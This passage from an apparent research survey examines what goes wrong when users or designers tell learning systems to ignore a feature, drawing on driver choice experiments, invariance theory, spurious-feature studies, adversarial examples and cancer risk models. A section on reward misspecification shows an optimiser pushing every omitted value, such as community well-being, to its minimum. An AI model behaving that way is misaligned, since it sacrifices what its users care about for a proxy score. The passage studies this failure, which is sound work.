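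Robots that learn by showing people two paths and asking which is better, as in the studies by Basu, Merker and their colleagues, also force a choice. An owner who doesn't care about colour may still pick the blue mug whenever the robot offers a blue one and a red one. If the robot infers that colour matters, it makes a missed declaration on the owner's behalf. It could avoid this by offering "either will do" as an answer.

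### Drivers who said they ignored the toll

Surveys about courts and cars record opinions, which researchers can't easily check against behaviour. Economists can make such a check in a choice experiment, where people choose repeatedly between options with different attributes and then say which attributes they ignored. Hess and Hensher (2010), in *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, did this with 205 drivers in Sydney. Each driver made 16 choices between their current route and two hypothetical ones. The researchers modelled the value of route i as

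Uᵢ = δᵢ + β₁·(free-flow time) + β₂·(time in slow traffic) + β₃·(running cost) + β₄·(toll) + β₅·(variability of travel time),

where each β is the weight of an attribute and δᵢ allows for a general preference for one of the routes, such as the current one. If people really ignored the toll, β₄ should be zero for them. The researchers therefore estimated separate weights for people who said they had ignored an attribute and people who had not.

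They also tried to identify which attributes each driver had ignored, using only the driver's choices. For each driver, the model estimated a weight for each attribute and the uncertainty of that weight. If the uncertainty was more than twice the size of the weight, they classed the driver as ignoring that attribute. The last two columns below are calculated from the published results.

| Attribute | Drivers who said they ignored it | Their average weight, relative to other drivers' | How many of them the model classed as using it |
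|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flow time | 26 | 95% | 20 (77%) |
| Time in slow traffic | 32 | 59% | 32 (100%) |
| Running cost | 59 | 49% | 52 (88%) |
| Toll | 18 | 37% | 17 (94%) |
| Variability of travel time | 61 | 94% | 42 (69%) |

Drivers made 196 claims to have ignored an attribute, and 163 of them (83%) conflicted with the model's classification. In 79 of the 112 cases where the model classed a driver as ignoring an attribute, the driver had not said so. Nineteen drivers both said they ignored variability and appeared to do so, when about 18 would be expected if their statements and behavior were unrelated.

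These counts depend on a cut-off that Hess and Hensher call rather arbitrary, and 16 choices give limited information about one person. They report that drivers classed by the model as ignoring an attribute had weights for it that were indistinguishable from zero. This is weak support for the method, because the model classed those drivers that way for having weights near zero in the same data.

The average weights in the third column are better evidence because they don't depend on the cut-off. All five differed significantly from zero among people who said they had ignored the attribute. Suppose two routes are identical except that one has a toll two dollars higher. If the model measures tolls in dollars, a driver with the average weight of those who said they ignored tolls would take the more expensive route about 34% of the time, compared with 14% for other drivers and 50% for someone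 who truly ignored tolls. However, Hess and Hensher mention unfinished work by Washington and Rose that used people's own statements in a different kind of model and found weights indistinguishable from zero.

Taking such statements at face value affects practical estimates, such as how much drivers would pay to save time, which economists calculate by dividing the weight of time by the weight of cost. Hensher (2004), in *Information Processing Strategies in Stated Choice Studies*, used Sydney commuters' reports of what they had ignored and found that assuming they had considered everything led to overestimates of what they would pay. Hensher, Rose and Greene, in *The implications of Willingness to Pay of Respondents Ignoring Specific Attributes* (2005), also found a significant difference. But if people who say they ignored the toll merely gave it less weight, setting its weight to zero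 introduces a different error.

Even a driver who did ignore the toll may not want a navigation system to ignore it. Hensher notes that people may skip an attribute because it doesn't matter to them or because the task is too complicated. As with Merker's distracted coffee carriers, an observer can't tell from behaviour alone which reason applies. Asking what the system should ignore gets closer to what people want, though the drivers' answers suggest that some will say "ignore it" when they mean "it matters less". For them, a moderate penalty on using the feature would be safer than deleting it.

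## Theory and tests of wrongly declaring a feature irrelevant

Wrongly telling a system to ignore a feature does more harm when the right action depends more on that feature, and in simple cases we can calculate how much more. A driver who cares a little about tolls but tells a navigation system to ignore them will pay slightly more than she would like. If an owner tells a robot to ignore what a mug is made of, the robot may break a glass one.

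### The smallest possible cost

Suppose one mug in ten is glass and the rest are ceramic, and the right grip force is 4 newtons for glass and 10 for ceramic. A policy that ignores material has to use the same force on both. If training minimises squared error, the best force is the average, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 newtons, and the remaining loss is 0.9 × 0.6² + 0.1 × 5.4² = 3.24, which is the variance of the right force across mugs.

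The general formula follows the same steps. Let a*(s) be the ideal action in state s, and let s₋ⱼ stand for every feature except j. A policy that ignores j must choose one action for each s₋ⱼ, and under squared error the best one is the average of the ideal actions. Even the best such policy therefore has an extra loss of

E[ Var(a*(s) | s₋ⱼ) ].

The variance measures how much the ideal action still changes when everything except j stays the same, and E averages over the situations the robot meets. Variation counts only if j alone explains it. If the glass mugs always stand on the top shelf, the policy can infer the material from the shelf and loses nothing.

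When the robot has to choose between separate actions, such as a firm or a gentle grip, it can't average them. The best policy then picks whichever action is right most often, and its error rate is

1 − E[ maxₐ P(a*(s) = a | s₋ⱼ) ].

If one mug in ten is glass, the formula gives an error rate of 1 − 0.9 = 10%. The policy grips every mug firmly, so it scores 90% overall, 100% on ceramic and 0% on glass. Gripping a random tenth of the mugs gently would lower the overall score to 82%. The formula treats breaking a glass mug and dropping a ceramic one as equally bad, but an owner might not. If breaking a glass mug is more than nine times as bad, the best policy that ignores material grips every mug gently and gets 90% of them wrong.

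More demonstrations reduce the benefit of correctly declaring a feature irrelevant but not the harm of doing so wrongly, so a declaration that was worth the risk with ten demonstrations may not be worth it with a thousand.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic invariance

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves both results in a more general form. It studies equivariant networks, whose output changes in a fixed way when the input does. For example, if the mug moves ten centimetres to the left, the arm reaches ten centimetres further left. Invariance is the special case in which the output doesn't change.

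In the proofs, all inputs that the network must treat alike form a group, such as the same scene with the mug in every possible material. When the network chooses between labels, it does best by giving each group its most common label, and the minimum error is the total probability of inputs with any other label. When it predicts a number such as grip force, the minimum error is the average variance within groups, weighted by how often each group occurs. The proofs assume that the network can represent any function that respects the constraint, and that conditions in use match those in training.

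Whether an invariance does harm depends on which inputs occur, so the theory distinguishes three types.

| Type | What happens when the feature changes | Digit turned upside down | Mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The new input occurs, with the same right answer | 0 | Ignoring colour when any mug will do |
| Incorrect | The new input occurs, with a different right answer | 6, which becomes 9 | Ignoring material when glass needs a gentler grip |
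| Extrinsic | The new input never occurs | 4 | Ignoring colour when every mug in the house is blue |

The same declaration can be correct in the kitchen and incorrect in the workshop, so Wang and colleagues define the types separately for each input and each change.

One test of the theory used printed digits and a network that ignored rotation and reflection. Such a network has to give a 6 and a 9 the same answer. These make up a fifth of all digits, so the formula predicts at least 10% errors. The network recognised 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network, and did as well as the ordinary network on the other digits. Its overall accuracy was slightly better than predicted, probably because an upside-down 9 is not quite a 6 in some fonts. On handwritten digits, accuracy on 2s fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, because a flipped 2 can look like a 5. Someone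 who declares orientation irrelevant might think of the confusion between 6 and 9 but would probably miss the one between 2 and 5.

In a robot simulation, some tasks were to stack two blocks, and others were to sort them by pushing a red block to the left and a yellow one to the right. The policy had to mirror its actions whenever the scene was mirrored. This works for stacking, but it leaves the policy unable to tell left from right, so it can sort correctly only half the time. If a share c of the tasks is stacking, the policy's success rate can't exceed 0.5 + 0.5c, and the measured rates were close to this limit.

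Extrinsic invariance is harder to judge. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), which introduced the three types, suggested it may even help learning. Wang and colleagues show it can also hurt. They repeated the sorting task with different shades of grey on the two sides of the table, so that a mirrored scene never occurred. The constrained policy could in principle have used the shades to tell left from right, but it succeeded only 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary policy.

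Telling a robot to ignore colour can make it perform worse even when the colours never vary. If every mug in a house is blue and every bowl is white, a robot that has to ignore colour must tell them apart by shape, which may be harder. The robot can then do worse even though the owner is right that a white mug would still be a mug. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) prove for one kind of linear model that an invariant method can fall short of the best performance even when the right answer doesn't depend on the feature. On real datasets, they found that invariance helped in some cases but not in others, particularly when the feature's pattern in the data also predicted the answer.

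### The cost of removing a feature that really is irrelevant

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) explains this effect with a small example. The right answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the model can also use a redundant feature, s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2, so the model learns nothing directly about z₂.

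Training tends to find the smallest weights that fit the data. Without s, these are 2 for z₁ and 0 for z₂. With s, the model puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, so it predicts 2z₁ + αz₂. If α = 2, this prediction is exactly right and removing s makes the model worse, but if α = −2, removing s makes it better. Nobody can tell from the training example alone whether removing s helps, because that depends on data outside it.

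The same thing happened with photographs of celebrities. Khani and Liang trained networks on 1,000 photographs to predict whether someone was wearing lipstick, with or without an extra label for earrings. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| People in the photographs | Share of photographs | With the earrings label | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
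| Only earrings | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Only lipstick | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| Everyone | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

Removing the label lowered overall accuracy by one point. Accuracy rose by 6 to 26 points for people wearing only one of the two items and fell for everyone else. On a dataset of online comments, replacing words such as "gay" with a neutral token lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. For comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic ones and rose by 19 points on harmless ones.

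These tests favour keeping the feature, because earrings and lipstick were correlated in the test photographs just as they had been in training. When Khani and Liang counted a prediction as right only if it was right with either earrings label, the accuracy of the network that received the label fell to 66.7%. Removing the label therefore lowers accuracy a little while the correlation holds, but helps when it breaks.

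They also reduced the accuracy lost by leaving out the label. They had the network with the label classify 50,000 unlabelled photographs, then trained a network without the label to reproduce its answers. This raised overall accuracy from 82.5% to 83.2%. It made little difference for the comments, partly because the identity word itself makes some of them toxic, as Garg and colleagues had found.

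### What happens to a feature left out of a reward

A policy that copies demonstrations and ignores the laptop will pass it at whatever distances the demonstrations contain. A robot that searches for the path with the highest reward may do worse. If its reward covers speed and spills but not the laptop, carrying the coffee straight over the keyboard can earn more reward than a detour, which takes longer.

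*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this situation mathematically. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase together. The robot's reward includes only J of these attributes, where J < L.

Their first theorem states that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its reward is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in its reward, so the optimisation would not have finished. Omitting a feature therefore leads the optimiser to reduce it, not just neglect it.

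One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose each starts at 5, for a total of 20, and can't go below zero. A system that maximises only the first two will raise them to about 7.1 each and reduce the others to zero. The sum of those two rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to about 14.1.

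The second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit, whatever algorithm the robot uses. First, any change to the world, taken far enough, must become either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, if each further gain in an attribute is worth less relative to what must be given up to get it. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh every gain.

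A kitchen meets these conditions only in part. The loss is limited, because coffee can ruin a laptop only once, and a robot arm chooses among a fairly small number of paths. The omitted feature must also compete with something in the reward, as distance from the laptop competes with speed. The colour of a mug usually doesn't, but if the blue mug is at the back of the cupboard and the red one is at the front, a robot rewarded for speed will always bring the red one.

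### Changes in meaning that a model does not notice

Someone who knows what a system ignores can also exploit the system. A robot that has learned to ignore the writing on bottles will pour cleaning fluid as readily as water. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for large changes to an input that leave a model's output the same. Most research on attacks concerns the opposite problem, in which a tiny change that should make no difference alters the output.

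Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards. It converts an image into a list of numbers, only some of which determine the class. They combined those numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then turned the combination back into an image. The result looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same scores for all 1,000 classes as the first. A similar attack worked on a standard network. Nobody had told these networks to ignore anything. The researchers attribute the problem partly to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the relevant evidence.

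*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes excessive invariance that came from the designers. A common defence against attacks trains a model to keep its output the same when the input changes by less than some size ε. In effect, the designer declares that changes this small never matter. This can be wrong for images of handwritten digits, where changing just 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5.

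Tramèr and colleagues made such images and showed them to 40 people. With ε = 0.4, their automatic method changed the digit people saw in 37% of cases, and editing by hand changed it in 88%. They then tested a model with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy under any change of that size. Its answers matched people's on 63% of the automatic images and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still the right answer. Similarly, a proof that a robot ignores material would not establish whether the robot should ignore it.

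All the defended models agreed with people less often than an undefended one, and training for a larger ε increased the disagreement. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images, which truly are harmless, improved agreement but not to the level of the undefended model. The experiments used simple digits because no one could yet train strongly robust models on more complex images.

Robot policies can also ignore things that matter. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that policies with over 90% success on a standard benchmark fell to 0% when the test changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Some kept making grasping movements after an irrelevant item replaced the target, and their actions stayed the same when the instruction was nonsense. *LIBERO-Plus* found that models tended to ignore instructions completely. One explanation, based on an audit of training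 data in *LangGap* (2026), is that fewer than 2% of the instructions are linguistically unique, so a policy can learn to do without them.

Chen and colleagues' tests with competing instructions showed that such policies respond to some text. But if a robot ignores the word "blue", its owner cannot fix that by declaring more features irrelevant.

### Tests with deliberately poor feedback

Researchers could measure how quickly performance falls by giving a system more and more wrong declarations and recording its accuracy. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reports a related but milder test of six methods that correct image classifiers. Each training image had a small grey square in one corner whose shade revealed the right answer, but in the test images the shade was random. A classifier given no feedback relied on the square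 and reached 78.9% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 98.8% for one trained without squares.

The feedback was a mask marking the pixels to ignore. The researchers generated the masks by computer, so no users took part. A correct mask covered the whole square, an incomplete one covered its top half, and an "arbitrary" one covered a patch near the edge that contained neither the square nor the digit. The table shows how four of the methods changed accuracy, in percentage points.

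| Method | What it does with the marked pixels | Correct mask | Incomplete mask | Arbitrary mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | Penalises the output's sensitivity to them | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| RBR | Penalises another measure of their influence | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 |
| CDEP | Penalises their contribution to the output | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 |
| CE | Adds training images in which they are random | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 |

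Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the methods are generally robust to feedback of varying quality. The table supports this for RRR, but less so for the other methods. CE, the method most like Peng and colleagues' data augmentation, lost two thirds of its benefit when the mask was incomplete, because half of the square remained in the added images. CDEP improved almost as much with a useless mask as with a correct one, so its success is weak evidence of the feedback's value. RBR lost 22 points on digits and 37 on pictures of clothes, and the researchers suspect that its training collapsed.

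None of these masks declared a relevant feature irrelevant. The arbitrary mask covered a patch near the edge that was irrelevant, so it was correct but useless, and the incomplete mask only left something out. A wrong declaration would have covered the digit. A classifier that completely ignored the digit would have only the grey square to use, and with ten digits and random shades it would be right about 10% of the time. The study also tested each type of mask at a single level, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes with the share of errors.

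*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) describes work by Dasgupta and Sabato on learners that receive feedback about features from a teacher who sometimes breaks the rules. They proved an upper limit on the learner's mistakes that depends on how many times the teacher breaks them. This shows that a learner can be designed to tolerate some bad feedback, but not how much damage one wrong answer would do to a particular robot.

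### Leaving race out of a cancer model

In medicine, people have seriously proposed removing a feature, and researchers have measured the result. After surgery for colorectal cancer, doctors can use a patient's estimated risk of recurrence to decide how closely to monitor them. Some hospitals have removed race from such risk tools for fear of treating patients differently because of it. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compared models with and without race and ethnicity, using the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California.

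They counted a patient as high-risk if the model estimated at least a 5% chance of recurrence within three years. The table shows the share of recurrences the models missed and the share of other patients they wrongly flagged.

| Patients | Missed, without race | Missed, with race | Wrongly flagged, without race | Wrongly flagged, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
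| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

The two models distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk patients equally well overall, and each missed about 7% of recurrences. They differed only in how those errors were distributed across groups. Each group's size and recurrence rate suggest that the model without race missed about 7 recurrences among White patients and 27 among others, while the model with race missed about 17 and 18. These numbers are small, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

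Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may lead to worse predictions and care for minority patients. For Black patients, the model without race tended to overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones, and including race largely corrected this. But the model without race had the most equal rates of wrongly flagged patients across groups, and it scored higher for White and Black patients on a measure that weighs the benefit of finding recurrences against the burden of unnecessary tests. Which model is better therefore depends on which kinds of error matter most, and for which patients.

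*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* reports a similar pattern. Without race, the model overestimated risk for some groups and underestimated it for others. With race, it identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian and White women. Race can carry information partly because medical records are better for some people than for others. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* tests a model that gives a recorded family history of cancer a different weight for Black patients.

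Race doesn't have to cause cancer to return for any of this to hold. Khor and colleagues attribute differences between groups largely to structural inequality. A patient could reasonably say that race shouldn't matter, but a model that ignored race might miss that patient's recurrence.

### Ways to limit the damage

A penalty is gentler than deletion, but how much protection it gives depends on how common the neglected case is. Let p be the share of glass mugs, and let a₁ and a₂ be the forces the policy uses on glass and ceramic. Training minimises

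p(a₁ − 4)² + (1 − p)(a₂ − 10)² + λ(a₁ − a₂)²,

where λ sets how strongly training punishes any difference between the two. The solution keeps a share p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p) + λ) of the correct difference of 6 newtons. The table shows the resulting force on glass, which should be 4 newtons.

| Penalty λ | If 10% of mugs are glass | If 50% are glass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
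| 0.09 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| No difference allowed | 9.4 | 7.0 |

With λ = 0.09, the policy keeps 74% of the difference if half the mugs are glass, 50% if a tenth are, and 10% if one in a hundred is. A soft penalty therefore protects least against errors about rare cases, which are probably the ones users forget. In Masked IRL, a penalty did better than deletion, but the comparison used simulated people rather than users' own declarations.

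Another approach is to drop the invariance only where the data contradict it. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) trains two predictors of what will happen next, one constrained to respect the invariance and one without that constraint. The system then trains without the constraint only where their predictions differ unusually strongly. In simulated control tasks, this kept most of the reduction in training data and worked better than applying the constraint everywhere. The experiments did not involve users, and the method needs experience of the cases in which the declaration fails, so it would not catch an error about glass mugs if the robot had never handled one.

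A policy can also recover from a wrong declaration if it receives the original input alongside the masked one, as in the cautious version of language-guided abstraction. The drawback is that the policy can go back to using the feature even when the user was right to rule it out. A compromise is to mask the policy's input but store the full recordings, so that engineers can retrain the policy if the declaration turns out to be wrong.

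A few tests can be enough if they vary the feature. If an owner tries the robot on ten randomly chosen mugs and a tenth of all mugs are glass, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten is glass. Testing one ceramic and one glass mug would reveal the problem. A good test also checks for both kinds of error, which are responding to an irrelevant feature and ignoring a relevant one. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that match images with captions. It measures how much a model's score changes when a caption is reworded without changing its meaning, and how often the score falls when the caption names the wrong object, colour or number. Both measures are needed because a model that ignored captions entirely would do perfectly on the first and fail the second.

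Engineers can also check a feature before training the policy. Lawrence and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the original data from copies in which the feature has random values. If the classifier succeeds, the feature follows some pattern in the data, and someone should find out whether that pattern matters before training the policy to ignore the feature. Success alone doesn't prove that the feature is relevant, because the classifier may be using a harmful spurious correlation.

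A system can ask for confirmation by showing the user what ignoring a feature would lead to, such as a simulation of the robot gripping a glass mug as firmly as a ceramic one. Peng and colleagues' laboratory study partly tested this with users, and about one answer in five was still wrong when the feature mattered. However, participants saw only one alternative, which showed a success. An example of the robot failing because it ignored the feature might work better. The robot that Merker and colleagues tested did not show people the consequences of ignoring the feature it named.

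Finally, users should be able to take back a declaration. Gramelt et al. (2024), in *Interactive Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial Settings*, list reversibility among the principles for systems that learn from corrections, because feedback can make a system worse. They also list always honouring the user's feedback, which is much safer if the user can undo it. FLEX, which revises its features after each correction, lets users reverse a declaration, but its user study compared whole systems and did not measure how often people noticed and reversed their own wrong declarations.

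Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a theoretical reason to expect reversibility to help. In their model, a person who regularly updates the reward to cover whatever currently matters most can keep improving the outcome. This requires the robot not to waste resources, and to change the world slowly enough for the person to respond. They also show that a robot does no harm to omitted attributes if it leaves them as they are, though they acknowledge that this is hard when the list of attributes is long and unknown. A laptop's owner has no time to respond once coffee spills on it. Where a mistake would be permanent like this, the robot should confirm or test the declaration before acting on it.
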